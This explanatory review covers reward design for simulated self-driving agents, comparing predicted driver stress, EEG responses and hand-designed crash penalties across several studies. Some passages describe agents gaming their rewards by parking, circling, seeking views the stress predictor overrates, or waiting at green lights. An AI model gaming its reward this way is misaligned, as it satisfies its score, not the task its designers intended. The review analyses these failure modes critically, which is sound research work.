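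| 10 | 0.1 | −9 | 6 |
| 50 | 0.02 | −9.8 | 1.2 |
| 95 | 0.011 | −9.9 | 0.6 |

In the first episode, the collision penalty is zero, so only the stress reward discourages a crash. From the eighth episode on, the penalty is larger than the survival bonus. McDuff and Kapoor found that episodes lasted longer with this schedule than with their best fixed weight, which they attribute to optimising for safety first.

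The stress reward loses half its weight after one episode and three quarters by the fourth. Its total weight over the first 95 episodes equals about five episodes of pure stress reward. But a deep Q-network reuses stored experience, so the early episodes could have a longer influence. If the program stores each reward as first calculated, the agent keeps learning from those episodes with a high stress weight until they leave the memory. If it recalculates old rewards with the current λ, that influence disappears. McDuff and Kapoor do not say which method they used.

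Fading the stress reward partly corrects the change in policy, because the total reward approaches the extrinsic reward. The stress weight never reaches zero under this schedule, but its effect on the best policy is probably small by the end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, that reduces the extra reward so that the original best policy is restored by the end of training.

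Removing the extra reward does not undo what the agent has already learned from it. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* makes this point about its own bonus, which fades to zero. An agent that spent its early training in open spaces may have little experience of the narrow passages it now needs to use. Fading out the stress reward also removes any protection it gave against forgetting how to avoid crashes.

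Sudden changes in the reward could also disrupt learning. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) compares instant, linear and smoothly curved transitions between two rewards for robots. The paper hypothesizes that an instant switch can shift the value estimates and make the policy unstable. McDuff and Kapoor's schedule makes its largest change between the first and second episodes, when the network has learned little that the change could disrupt.

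### How an agent can exploit the predictor

Standing still is the simplest way to collect stress reward without doing the task. At λ = 0.25, a car parked on the open road earns 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 per step. This is less than the 0.725 for driving on the open road at half speed, but more than the 0.475 for driving through the gap at full speed. If the road ahead is an endless series of gaps, the agent earns more by staying parked whenever λ is below one third.

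If there is open road beyond the gap, going through means a short period of stress followed by a long period of better rewards. With γ = 0.99, this is worthwhile if the gap takes fewer than about 69 steps to cross. With a lower γ, the agent would avoid some shorter gaps too. McDuff and Kapoor observed that agents with a low λ could settle for small movements while staying safe, as one would expect from this calculation.

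An agent can also seek out images for which the predictor is wrong, such as views missing from the drivers' recordings. It might stop with its camera against a blank wall, or on a ramp with mostly sky in view. If the predictor gives such an image a high score, possibly even above 1, the agent is rewarded for returning to it.

This can happen even with ordinary prediction errors, because the agent's search favours images that score too high. Suppose an agent could choose among 1,000 views, with independent, normally distributed errors as large as the combined network's test error of 0.115. The largest overestimate would be about 0.37. If that view had a true amplitude of 0.5, it would score 0.87, higher than the open road in the example. Errors on unfamiliar images could be much larger.

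McDuff and Kapoor do not report their agents exploiting errors of this kind, and the collision penalty would discourage some of the oddest views. But they describe no updates to the predictor during the agent's training, so the agent could keep exploiting any error it found. Limiting the predictor's output to between 0 and 1 would be an easy precaution. Another would be to use the lowest score from the four drivers' separate networks, so that an agent would need to find a view that all four overrated.

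### Adding the prediction to action scores

A designer can also use the predicted response to choose actions directly, without training the agent further. In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) did this mainly with predicted smiles, but also tested a version with predicted stress. They first trained a network on 50,000 images to imitate a person's driving. For each of five steering angles, from 40 degrees left to 40 degrees right, the network outputs the probability that the person would have chosen that angle.

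A second network then scores the view in the direction of each angle, and the car takes the angle with the highest sum:

action score = probability from imitation + w × predicted response

Suppose the imitation network assigns a probability of 0.5 to going straight and 0.3 to a slight left turn. If the predicted calm is 0.4 for going straight and 0.55 for turning left, then with w = 2 the scores are 1.3 and 1.4, so the car turns left.

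Zadok and colleagues chose this approach because reinforcement learning needs very many episodes. The approach also avoids the survival bonus, since the car compares only the next actions and never adds up future rewards. For the same reason, it cannot learn to accept a brief tight gap to reach open road. The car could not stand still in their test because it drove at a constant 2.5 metres per second.

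The weight w needs to be chosen as carefully as λ. Zadok and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one that let the car cover the most ground, 2 for the stress version and 6 for the smile version. At w = 2, a difference of more than 0.5 in predicted calm overrides the imitation network even when that network is completely certain. They used the same kind of driving test to choose the weights and to compare the methods, so the reported performance may be somewhat inflated.

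The predictor also has to keep running whenever the car drives. Adding the smile predictor slowed Zadok and colleagues' system from 41.6 to 28.9 frames per second on a desktop graphics card. With reinforcement learning, the designer can discard the predictor after training, because the agent's policy already reflects its predictions.

### Calculating arousal without measuring it

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, calculate a simulated driver's arousal from the outcomes it predicts, with no bodily recordings. Active inference is a theory in which an agent chooses actions that should bring about the outcomes it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. At each moment, the simulated driver predicts many possible futures for its current plan. The share of predicted states that contain a collision gives a probability, p, and arousal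 is proportional to the uncertainty about whether a collision will happen:

−[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

Predicted arousal is zero when a collision is impossible or certain, and highest when the probability of a collision is 0.5. It rises steeply at first, so a 1% chance of a collision already produces about 8% of the maximum arousal. Schumann and colleagues rejected a simpler measure based on uncertainty about where other cars are. Drivers perceive nearby cars more precisely, so that measure would have made a distant car more arousing than one about to hit them.

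The researchers tested the model in two simulated situations, one where an oncoming car could swerve into the driver's lane and one where a car at a junction could fail to give way. Arousal rose when the other car broke the rules and fell once the driver had avoided it, as one would expect of a person, but they did not compare the model with human data.

Predicted arousal also fell just before an unavoidable crash, because the outcome was no longer uncertain. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that a real driver would probably remain aroused, not knowing how bad the injuries would be. Emotion does not affect behaviour in their model, so the drop is only an inaccuracy. It would be dangerous if an agent were rewarded for low predicted arousal, because the agent could increase its reward by making a crash certain.

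Unlike McDuff and Kapoor's predictor, the model accounts for speed and the movements of other cars. But a designer who already has a collision probability could penalize the agent for it directly, without first converting it into arousal. That penalty would keep rising as a crash became more likely.

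## What the agents learned in simulated driving

When predicted stress was part of the reward, McDuff and Kapoor's agents learned three driving tasks faster and drove longer before crashing. Zadok and colleagues later added a similar prediction to a car that copied a human driver. That car crashed less often but covered less ground per second.

### Three tasks in one maze

McDuff and Kapoor tested their agent on three tasks in the simulated maze, each with its own extrinsic reward:

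- In the speed task, the agent earned its current speed at every step.
- In the distance task, it earned its straight-line distance from the start at every step.
- In the goal task, it earned 10 points for reaching the goal and nothing before that.

In all three tasks, a collision cost 10 points and ended the episode.

The distance task rewards the agent for being far from the start, whether or not it is still moving. A car that stays 40 metres away keeps earning 40 per step. The speed task is also odd, because McDuff and Kapoor mention only steering angles as controls. If the agent had no accelerator or brake, it could change its speed only indirectly, for example by turning less sharply.

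For each task, McDuff and Kapoor compared several values of the reward weight λ and averaged the results over 10 training runs, because how well the same program learns can vary greatly between runs. They scored every agent on extrinsic reward alone, even if it had trained partly or wholly on the stress reward. This makes the comparison fairer, because an agent could not score well just by staying in calm scenes.

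McDuff and Kapoor's graphs show "average extrinsic reward per episode", which could mean the total for an episode or the average per step. If one car drives at speed 0.6 for 100 steps and crashes, and another drives at 0.4 for 200 steps and crashes, the slower car has the higher total after the collision penalty (70 points against 50) but the lower average per step (0.35 against 0.5). If the graphs show totals, an agent could improve its score in the speed task just by avoiding a crash for longer.

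### Faster learning with a mixed reward

In all three tasks, agents that received a mixture of the two rewards learned faster than agents that received only one. Mid-range weights such as λ = 0.25 best combined fast learning with success at the task. Agents with a higher λ became better at the task but needed longer training.

The stress reward's clearest benefit is therefore faster learning early in training. With longer training, an agent with a high λ might do as well or better. Faster learning is still valuable if each crash during training is expensive.

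The paper calls the improvement significant but does not report its size or a statistical test. It also identifies λ = 0.25 as a good weight from the same curves used to show its advantage, and the best of several noisy results usually looks a little better than it is. The overall pattern is more convincing than the result for any one weight, because mixtures did better than both extremes in three different tasks.

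McDuff and Kapoor attribute the faster learning largely to the stress reward arriving at every step. This makes sense for the goal task, where the agent otherwise receives no reward until it arrives or crashes. It explains less about the speed and distance tasks, which already had a reward at every step. There, the stress reward must have helped in some other way, perhaps by giving lower scores near walls or by adding to the survival bonus.

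### Longer episodes

McDuff and Kapoor use episode length as a proxy for caution, because a crash ends the episode. Longer episodes also mean fewer crashes during training. An hour of driving includes 180 crashes if episodes average 20 seconds, and 90 if they average 40 seconds.

In all three tasks, agents with a stress reward had longer episodes than the ordinary agent. Those with a low λ reached long episodes sooner, while those with a high λ improved little. A low λ also weakens the collision penalty, but the stress reward more than made up for this. However, the survival bonus may explain much of the improvement.

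A long episode does not always mean good driving. Agents with little or no extrinsic reward stayed safe by making only small movements. If they could only steer, they may have been circling in an open space. A car can circle for a long time without learning to get past an obstacle. In the goal task, an agent that wanders safely can also have longer episodes than one that drives straight to the goal.

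Fading out the stress reward lengthened episodes further, but the schedule also restored most of the collision penalty within ten episodes. The longer episodes could be due to the early stress reward, the stronger penalty later, or both. A full penalty alone cannot explain them, since the ordinary agent had one from the start and crashed sooner. A researcher could separate the two effects by keeping the penalty at 10 points under every schedule and varying only the other rewards.

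### A car that could not slow down

Zadok and colleagues' follow-up avoids several of these problems. Their car drove at a constant speed, so it could not stay safe by slowing down or parking. It steered by adding predicted stress to an imitation network's scores, without reinforcement learning.

A predictor that ignored the image would have added the same number to the scores of all five steering angles. This would not have changed which angle scored highest, so it would have had no effect on the driving. If the stress version really did drive better, it must be because its predictions differed between views.

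The researchers built their own network, smaller than McDuff and Kapoor's. Its convolutional layers took a colour image and predicted both a smile and a pulse response. For the smile data, the researchers filmed the faces of five drivers, aged 23 to 40, who explored the maze for an average of 11 minutes each. Software scored the smile in each frame. The researchers describe no new pulse recordings, so the pulse data probably came from the original four drivers.

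To test each version, the researchers placed the car at a random point in a maze measuring 2,490 by 1,500 metres and let it drive. Whenever it hit something, they moved it to a new random point, and they ended the test after 2,000 seconds. They counted ground within 3 metres of the car's path as covered. Two very simple policies, random steering and driving straight ahead, serve as a measure of the maze's difficulty.

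| Policy | Collisions in 2,000 seconds | Mean time to collision (seconds) | Area covered per drive (m²) | Area covered per second (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | 230 | 7.6 | 108 | 14.23 |
| Straight ahead | 206 | 8.3 | 115 | 13.86 |
| Imitation only | 38 | 52.9 | 727 | 13.75 |
| Imitation and predicted stress | 23 | 87.6 | 953 | 10.87 |
| Imitation and predicted smiles | 27 | 79.8 | 1,059 | 13.28 |

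Adding predicted stress reduced collisions by 39% and increased the mean time to a collision by 66%. These figures measure nearly the same thing, because the mean time is roughly 2,000 seconds divided by the number of collisions. At its constant speed, the car travelled about 219 metres between crashes, compared with 132 metres for imitation alone. It clearly improved on the imitation network but still drove very badly.

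### Safer driving over less new ground

The version with predicted stress covered 21% less ground per second than imitation alone. Its longer drives probably explain some of this gap, because a car that drives for longer is more likely to cross ground it has already covered. But the version with predicted smiles drove for almost as long and covered nearly as much ground per second as imitation alone.

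A car moving at 2.5 metres per second covers a strip 6 metres wide, so it can cover about 15 square metres of new ground per second if it never overlaps its own path. Imitation alone reached 92% of that rate, the smile version 89% and the stress version 72%. The stress version therefore spent roughly a quarter of its time on ground it had already covered in the same drive, either by doubling back or by turning tightly.

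We would expect this from a car that turns towards whichever view the predictor rates calmest. If the predictor gives a narrow entrance a low score, the car turns back into the open area, then does the same at the next entrance. An agent trained with reinforcement learning would not necessarily explore as slowly, because it can in principle learn to pass through a short stretch of predicted stress to reach open space beyond.

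Area per second is a poor measure of exploration by itself, because random steering scored highest. A car that crashes after eight seconds hardly has time to cross its own path, and the researchers then move it to fresh ground. Area per drive is more useful because it shows how much the car explored per crash. The smile version did best on this measure, with 1,059 square metres, followed by the stress version with 953.

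Neither predicted smiles nor predicted stress made the car cover more ground in a fixed time. At the rates in the table, 2,000 seconds of driving would cover about 27,500 square metres with imitation alone, 26,600 with predicted smiles added and 21,700 with predicted stress added. Zadok and colleagues say the smile version covered significantly more space in the allotted time. The table does not support this unless the imitation-only car's separate drives overlapped more than the smile version's.

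The cars explored to collect images for training other computer-vision systems. Zadok and colleagues trained a network to compress and restore each car's images, then measured how realistic the output looked, with lower scores being better. The score was 275.4 for imitation alone, 248.7 with predicted stress and 242.7 with predicted smiles. The stress version therefore collected more useful images than imitation alone, even though it explored slowly. However, the score is only loosely related to good driving, because the car that drove straight into walls also beat imitation, with a score of 260.9.

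### Could the result be luck?

Zadok and colleagues report one set of numbers for each car, with no error bars, and the collision counts are small enough for chance to matter. If crashes happen independently and two cars are equally safe, a gap as large as the one between imitation alone (38 collisions) and the stress version (23) would occur about 7% of the time. A gap as large as the one between imitation alone and the smile version (27) would occur about 20% of the time. The difference of four collisions between the stress and smile versions is no evidence that either was safer.

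A longer test would have reduced this uncertainty with little extra effort. If the cars had kept crashing at the same rates for 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours, the counts would have been 152 and 92, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers chose the weight on predicted stress based on how much ground the car covered, which probably also makes the collision result look slightly better. A car usually has to avoid crashing to cover a lot of ground, so a lucky run at one weight would improve both measures. Imitation alone had no weight to tune, so it did not have this advantage. In the method's favor, the researchers did not tune the weight to reduce collisions directly. A weight chosen for that purpose might have reduced them further but made exploration even slower.

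If the improvement is real, it may not depend on stress. Training on predicted smiles reduced collisions by a similar amount, although people do not smile because a road is safe. Both predictions came from the same network and may have favoured open views. If so, a measure of open space might have worked equally well, but Zadok and colleagues did not test one.

They also report that when they built such comparison systems with reinforcement learning, the cars crashed significantly sooner. They give no numbers and do not say how long they trained those systems, so this is weak evidence against McDuff and Kapoor's results. But it suggests that McDuff and Kapoor's agents could have learned faster than an ordinary deep Q-network and still been poor drivers.

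### A passenger's interest as a reward

Before either study, Shih, Jangraw and colleagues used bodily signals to change how a virtual car drove (*Towards personalized human AI interaction*, 2017). The signals indicated a passenger's interest in roadside objects, so the experiment does not test whether stress can teach safe driving. But it includes a control with random labels, which McDuff and Kapoor's experiments lack.

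The signals came from an earlier experiment in which people travelled through virtual streets and counted objects in an assigned category, such as grand pianos. Sensors recorded their brain activity, pupil size and how long they looked at each object. A classifier learned to recognise the reaction to a target, and a computer-vision program extended the labels to similar objects that the person had not seen. Shih and colleagues call the result subjective interest, though the participants were looking for assigned targets.

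The agent followed another car that sped up and slowed down unpredictably. It could accelerate, hold its speed or slow down. Its input was a simplified map from above instead of a camera image. It earned 1 point for staying between 5 and 60 metres behind the car ahead. Leaving that range cost 10 points and ended the drive. Objects stood in alleys along the road, with three non-targets for every target. The agent earned another 3 points while near an object the classifier had labelled a target and lost 1 point near any other object.

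As in McDuff and Kapoor's method, no passenger had to be present during training. The researchers explained that training would take too many hours for anyone to sit through, so they measured how often each person's classifier was wrong and made the reward wrong equally often.

Averaged across the 10 participants, the agents kept targets in view about 20% longer than non-targets. They also learned to keep a suitable distance, and the average drive lengthened to about 25 seconds. The difference between targets and non-targets appeared for eight of the participants. For the other two, the classifier had labelled 95% and 99% of the non-targets as targets, so the agent earned 3 points for nearly every object and gained little by keeping targets in view longer.

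For the control, Shih and colleagues made the labels right only half the time, so each object was worth 1 point on average, whether or not it was a target. The agent did not stay significantly longer near targets. This shows that the original preference came from information in the participants' signals, not from the extra reward alone.

Shih and colleagues' agent had an easier task than an agent that must learn from camera images. Its map showed targets and non-targets as markers of different brightness, so it only had to learn which brightness brought more reward. The hand-designed limits, rather than the passenger's signals, kept it at a safe following distance. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that a reward based on human signals can change how a car drives while a conventional reward keeps it at a safe distance.

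### Replication

McDuff and Kapoor co-wrote the later study with Zadok, so it is not an independent replication of their own. It also did not repeat the original learning experiment, because it used a different network and a car that did not learn from reward. A conference accepted McDuff and Kapoor's original paper, but reviewers usually judge an experiment from its description and don't rerun it.

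Another team could repeat much of the follow-up, because Zadok and colleagues published their code. Repeating the original experiment would also require McDuff and Kapoor's pulse recordings or new ones. A useful replication would train the predictor in one maze and the agent in another, because McDuff and Kapoor's results do not show whether the stress reward helps in places where no one has driven.

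A 2026 study by a different team, Zhuang and colleagues, supports the wider idea of rewarding an agent with a predicted human response, but it used a brain signal, so it does not test pulse amplitude.

None of these agents trained on predicted skin conductance. In 2017, Shih and colleagues suggested that skin conductance, heart rate variability, and facial expressions would be more practical signals than brain activity for real cars. They also proposed using signs of stress or arousal to make the ride more comfortable for each passenger.

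## Predicted stress against hand-designed penalties

Adding predicted stress to the reward helped simulated agents, but that alone does not make the recordings worth collecting, because a designer could instead write a better penalty without volunteers or sensors. Direct comparisons are scarce. McDuff and Kapoor tested predicted pulse amplitude against two hand-designed rewards, and Zhuang and colleagues tested a predicted brain response against several other training methods. Hand-designed rewards have improved considerably since the founding study.

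### What a fair comparison needs

Both rewards need the same amount of tuning. If a researcher tries five weights for the stress reward but only one size of collision penalty, the stress reward will probably look better even if the two are equally good. With a standard deviation of 10 points between training runs, picking the best of five equally good settings adds about 12 points through luck. Averaging each setting over 10 runs, as McDuff and Kapoor did, reduces this gain to about 4 points, and retraining the chosen setting from scratch removes it.

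The rewards should also be on the same scale. An agent that earns 0.9 per step loses more by crashing than one that earns 0.5, and a reward that varies only between 0.85 and 0.95 gives an agent little reason to prefer one scene to another. Rescaling both rewards to the same average and spread over the same images can correct for these differences.

Equal information is harder to define. The agents should receive the same input, but the rewards can draw on different sources. A simulator already provides exact distances and speeds, so a penalty that uses them is the right baseline for deciding whether to record drivers at all. To find out whether the drivers' pulse contributed anything, a researcher could train a second network to predict the distance to the wall from the same camera image and use its output as the reward.

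The comparison also needs the constant-reward control, to measure the survival bonus. Zhuang and colleagues, like McDuff and Kapoor, do not report one.

### A collision penalty of one size

McDuff and Kapoor's ordinary agent (λ = 1) had only the task reward and the 10-point collision penalty. They compared it with agents at several values of λ but report only one penalty size, so the tuning was unequal.

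Ten points may have been too small a penalty for a crash. If McDuff and Kapoor measured speed in metres per second, a car travelling at 5 m/s would earn back those points in two steps. The agent's main incentive to avoid crashes would then be the loss of future reward. Testing penalties of 100 and 1,000 points would have helped to show whether the ordinary agent crashed because it had no early warning or because the penalty was too small.

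The crash penalty shrinks to 2.5 points at λ = 0.25. The task reward shrinks by the same factor, so a crash still cancels the reward from as many steps of driving as before.

### Distance to the wall

McDuff and Kapoor asked whether their network was doing more than estimating the distance to the wall. To find out, they trained an agent with a different reward in place of predicted stress:

wall reward = 1 − exp(−distance to wall)

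The hand-designed penalty used the exact distance from the simulator, with λ kept at 0.25. The agent trained with this penalty was tested only on the speed task, where it earned less extrinsic reward and had shorter episodes than the agent trained with predicted stress.

The formula is a weak baseline because it levels off so close to the wall. Distances in the table are assumed to be in metres, and the table also includes a version that rises five times more slowly, 1 − exp(−distance/5).

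| Distance to wall | McDuff and Kapoor's wall reward | Slower version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 1 m | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 2 m | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 3 m | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 5 m | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Moving from 3 metres to 5 metres away adds only 0.04, or 0.03 after weighting. A car heading for a wall at 5 m/s covers the last 3 metres in 0.6 seconds, so the agent gets almost no warning until 0.6 seconds before impact. The slower version would distinguish much better between a tight corridor and an open area. McDuff and Kapoor report no other version of the formula, and they had already found that λ = 0.25 was a good weight for predicted stress.

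The result is still the paper's best evidence that the content of the predictions mattered, because the survival bonus probably doesn't explain it. The wall reward exceeds 0.6 whenever the car is more than about 0.9 metres from a wall, so it would have given a large survival bonus too. Unless the stress predictor's average output was even higher, the agent with predicted stress must have gained from how the predictions varied between scenes.

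McDuff and Kapoor believe that their network is "far richer than the simple distance-based measure" and captures the context of driving in confined spaces. They give avoiding fast turns and rollovers as examples. The network cannot recognise a fast turn directly from a still image. It might detect from the angle of the horizon that the car has started to tip, but that would be a late warning.

A simpler explanation is that the camera faces forward. McDuff and Kapoor do not say in which direction they measured the distance. If they used the nearest wall on any side, a car driving safely alongside a wall 1 metre away would get a reward of 0.63, while a car heading straight for a wall 3 metres ahead would get 0.95. A predictor that uses the view ahead could rank these scenes correctly, but so could a hand-designed reward based on the distance straight ahead, or on that distance divided by the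 car's speed. The experiment therefore shows that predicted stress beat one crude formula, but not whether it would beat a better one like these.

### A brain response instead of a pulse

Zhuang and colleagues ran the closest modern test of the idea. They used scalp electrodes to measure the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) rather than pulse or skin conductance. They analyzed data from 20 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. In one scenario, the driver followed a car that braked unexpectedly every 4 to 7 seconds while another car followed close behind. In the other, the driver had to turn left through traffic that did not give way.

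The researchers looked for a peak in brain activity that typically comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. This signal is much faster than skin conductance, so it is easier to match to the right image. They divided the recordings into strong and weak responses, with a threshold that put about half in each group. A small network then learned to predict the group from a sequence of images, with an average accuracy of 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

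The agent controlled only the accelerator and brake. Its reward at each step was:

reward = −p − 100 × collision − ω × idling + δ × gap reward

Here p is the predicted probability of a strong brain response. Collision is 1 when the car crashes and 0 otherwise, and idling is 1 when it moves slower than 0.2 m/s. The gap reward encourages a suitable following distance, measured in seconds. The weights are ω and δ.

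The predicted response can only subtract from the reward, so it biases the agent toward ending the episode rather than prolonging it. With γ = 0.99 and a constant p of 0.5, an agent that drove forever would lose a discounted total of 50 points, less than the 100 it would lose by crashing. But a constant penalty would still encourage the agent to finish its route quickly, so the constant-reward control is necessary.

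Zhuang and colleagues trained each version five times with different random seeds and tested it in a town where it had not trained. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.6 for each collision.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Starting from a copy of human driving | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
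| Human guidance during training | 44 ± 29 | 31 ± 30 |
| Constrained method that limits collisions | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
| Reward learned from human comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The predicted brain response had the highest average in both scenarios, but the spreads are wide. If they are standard deviations over the five runs, the 63-point advantage over plain training in emergency braking is nearly four times its standard error, which is convincing. The 12-point advantage in the left turn is only about 1.3 times its standard error. The advantages over the reward learned from human comparisons, 13 points and 8 points, are only about 0.6 times their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance.

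At least one published figure also appears to be wrong. Zhuang and colleagues give route completion for emergency braking as 85 ± 43, with a maximum of 100. Values between 0 and 100 that average 85 cannot have a standard deviation much above 38.

Even the best agents crashed often. Their average collision multiplier was 0.84 for emergency braking and 0.77 for the left turn. If each route ended at the first collision, about 40% of emergency braking routes and 57% of left-turn routes ended in a crash, compared with 85% and 80% for plain training.

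The constrained method comes closest to a well-tuned collision penalty. Such methods usually raise the penalty while the agent crashes too often and lower it when the agent drives safely. This one did better than plain training in emergency braking and worse in the left turn, though both differences are within the noise. This result suggests that a better penalty size would not have been enough to match training on the predicted brain response, but five runs of one such method are weak evidence.

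A penalty for a short time to collision would have been a more informative comparison. The simulator already calculated this time, because the researchers trained the driving network to predict it as a side task. The gap reward is no substitute, because it doesn't account for the speed of the car ahead. An agent driving at 8 m/s, 16 metres behind a car at the same speed, has a gap of 2 seconds. If the car ahead slows to 4 m/s and the distance falls to 14 metres, the gap only shrinks to 1.75 seconds, but the time to collision drops from infinity to 3.5 seconds.

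The brain-response predictor may have supplied this missing information by detecting when the car ahead braked. Zhuang and colleagues timed the brain responses from the moment the lead car braked. The predictor's images showed each object's category and outline but not brake lights, so the most useful clues were probably the lead car's size in the image and how quickly it grew. The brain response was also larger when drivers had to brake themselves than when the computer braked for them, so it seems to reflect the effort of responding as well as the danger.

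A researcher could settle this by training the same network to predict whether the time to collision is below, say, 3 seconds, and using that prediction as the penalty. If the agent drove equally well, the EEG recordings would have been unnecessary. The left-turn results are slight evidence that the network does more than detect braking, since that scenario has no lead car to follow. But the improvement there was small compared with the noise, and the paper does not explain which event in the left turn the brain responses were timed to.

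### What crash rate does a penalty accept?

A collision penalty implies a trade-off between getting somewhere and crashing, and many designers never calculate it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines rewards from 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. It studies 10 closely, and the trade-off could be calculated for nine of those. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher total to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked.

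For each reward, the researchers then found the crash rate at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

value of parking = p × value of a successful trip + (1 − p) × value of a crash

Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver, by the researchers' estimate, would still score higher on average by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

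The same calculation applies to McDuff and Kapoor's goal task. At λ = 1, the agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for a crash and earns nothing while parked, so driving is worthwhile if at least half of the trips succeed.

Adding a stress reward changes the result. Suppose a trip takes 100 steps, λ is 0.25 and the predictor always outputs 0.6. Without discounting, a successful trip earns 47.5 points, 100 steps of parking earn 45 and a crash halfway earns 20. Driving now earns more than parking only if at least about 91% of trips succeed, which allows at most about one crash for every 10 successful trips. This threshold is much stricter, even though the predictor in this example ignores the road, but it is still far too lenient for a real car. If parked scenes score higher than driving scenes by more than about 0.03 on average, the agent does better by never setting off.

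A crash penalty that reflects real safety standards would have to be enormous. If a successful 10 km trip is worth 10 points and staying parked is worth nothing, accepting one crash per million kilometres means setting the penalty at about a million points. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that an untrained agent might respond to a large penalty by staying parked. They suggest starting with a small penalty and increasing it as the agent improves. McDuff and Kapoor's fading schedule has a similar effect.

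Designers usually choose reward weights by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the agent drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the learning algorithm and roads used to tune it, and λ has the same problem.

Rewards learned from people still need these checks. Knox and colleagues point out that researchers have no obvious way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing what good driving is worth. They consider it unacceptable to trust one blindly in a safety-critical system. Anyone using a stress predictor could at least compare the total reward it produces for a safe trip, a crash and a parked car before training an agent.

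### Penalizing danger before the crash

A hand-designed reward can also give early warning. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues argue that researchers pay too little attention to reward design. Driving involves several conflicting aims, and the right balance depends on the region, the weather and the type of road. A single set of weights may therefore suit one setting and fail in another.

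The following year, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, proposed a reward that penalizes risky positions. For a car ahead in the same lane, the penalty depends on the gap between the two cars and a desired clearance:

penalty = [(gap / clearance)⁴ + 1]⁻⁴

The penalty is 1 when the cars touch, 0.78 at half the clearance and 0.06 at the full clearance. The researchers average two such penalties. One uses a fixed clearance of 2 metres, and the other uses the distance needed to stop safely if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. With their settings, this second clearance is about 3.5 metres when both cars travel at 3 m/s and 7.4 metres at 6 m/s. McDuff and Kapoor's wall reward, by contrast, levels off at the same distance whatever the speed. At intersections, where the cars' paths cross, the second penalty uses the time to collision instead.

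An agent loses between 25 and 50 points for a crash, with a larger penalty at higher speeds. The researchers trained deep Q-networks, the same kind of agent that McDuff and Kapoor used, and tested them at intersections they had not encountered in training. The table compares the complete reward with the same reward without the risk penalty.

| Traffic | Collisions without risk penalty | Collisions with it | Left the road without it | Left the road with it |
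|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| Dense | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that collision rates fell by 21% on average. Their table shows that this is a drop of 21 percentage points, or about 40% in relative terms. But agents with the risk penalty left the road more often, presumably to keep away from other cars. The combined rate of both failures fell by about 11 percentage points on average.

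The comparison is fairer than McDuff and Kapoor's in some respects. All versions used the same network, training time and learning settings, and the added term is never positive, so it creates no survival bonus. The main weakness is that the alternatives were simplified versions of the researchers' own reward, not the best rewards from other teams.

McDuff and Kapoor argue for bodily signals largely because they can warn of a crash before it happens. These results show that a formula can also provide a warning, using positions and speeds the simulator already has. Nobody appears to have compared this kind of reward with predicted stress.

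### Simple rewards and much more practice

Some of the best recent results come from simplifying the reward and giving the agent far more practice. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, reward an agent almost entirely for completing its route:

reward = percentage of route completed in this step × soft penalties − crash penalty

The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 that reduce the reward when the agent commits an offence such as speeding. A collision ends the episode and deducts 1 point, while completing a full route earns 100 points.

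The researchers compared this reward with one from Roach, an earlier driving agent whose reward includes separate terms for speed, position and direction. They also varied the mini-batch size, the number of examples the learning algorithm averages before each update. The scores are out of 100.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's complex reward | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
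| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Which reward performs better depends on the mini-batch size. A researcher who tried only a size of 256 would have concluded that the complex reward was better by 13 points. McDuff and Kapoor describe no similar check, so the advantage of predicted stress could also depend on their training settings.

Increasing training from 10 million to 300 million steps, with a larger mini-batch, raised the route-completion agent's score to 64. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, but the 42-point gap mostly reflects better settings and more training. With the best mini-batch size for each reward and about the same amount of experience, the gap was only 4 points. The simple reward's main advantage was that it kept working as training scaled up. A planner with hand-written rules scored higher, at 73.

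Roach's reward also led some agents to wait at green lights, because standing still at the next red light earned the full reward for correct speed. A car that parks to keep predicted stress low exploits its reward in the same way. Route completion avoids this because the agent can't earn more than 100 points, however long it waits.

Jaeger and colleagues added a constant survival bonus when they used a second simulator, nuPlan, because it keeps running after the car finishes its route and the agent would otherwise have had no reason to avoid a crash during the remaining time. Their agent scored about 91 out of 100, close to the best rule-based planner. A survival bonus can therefore be a sensible part of a reward, and a designer can add one without a stress predictor.

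Their reward also fails the first check by Knox and colleagues. A car that crashes halfway earns 49 points, while a parked car earns nothing. The reward still trained a good driver because completing the route safely earns twice as much as crashing halfway. The check matters most when the agent cannot yet drive safely and a designer has to decide whether to let it on the road.

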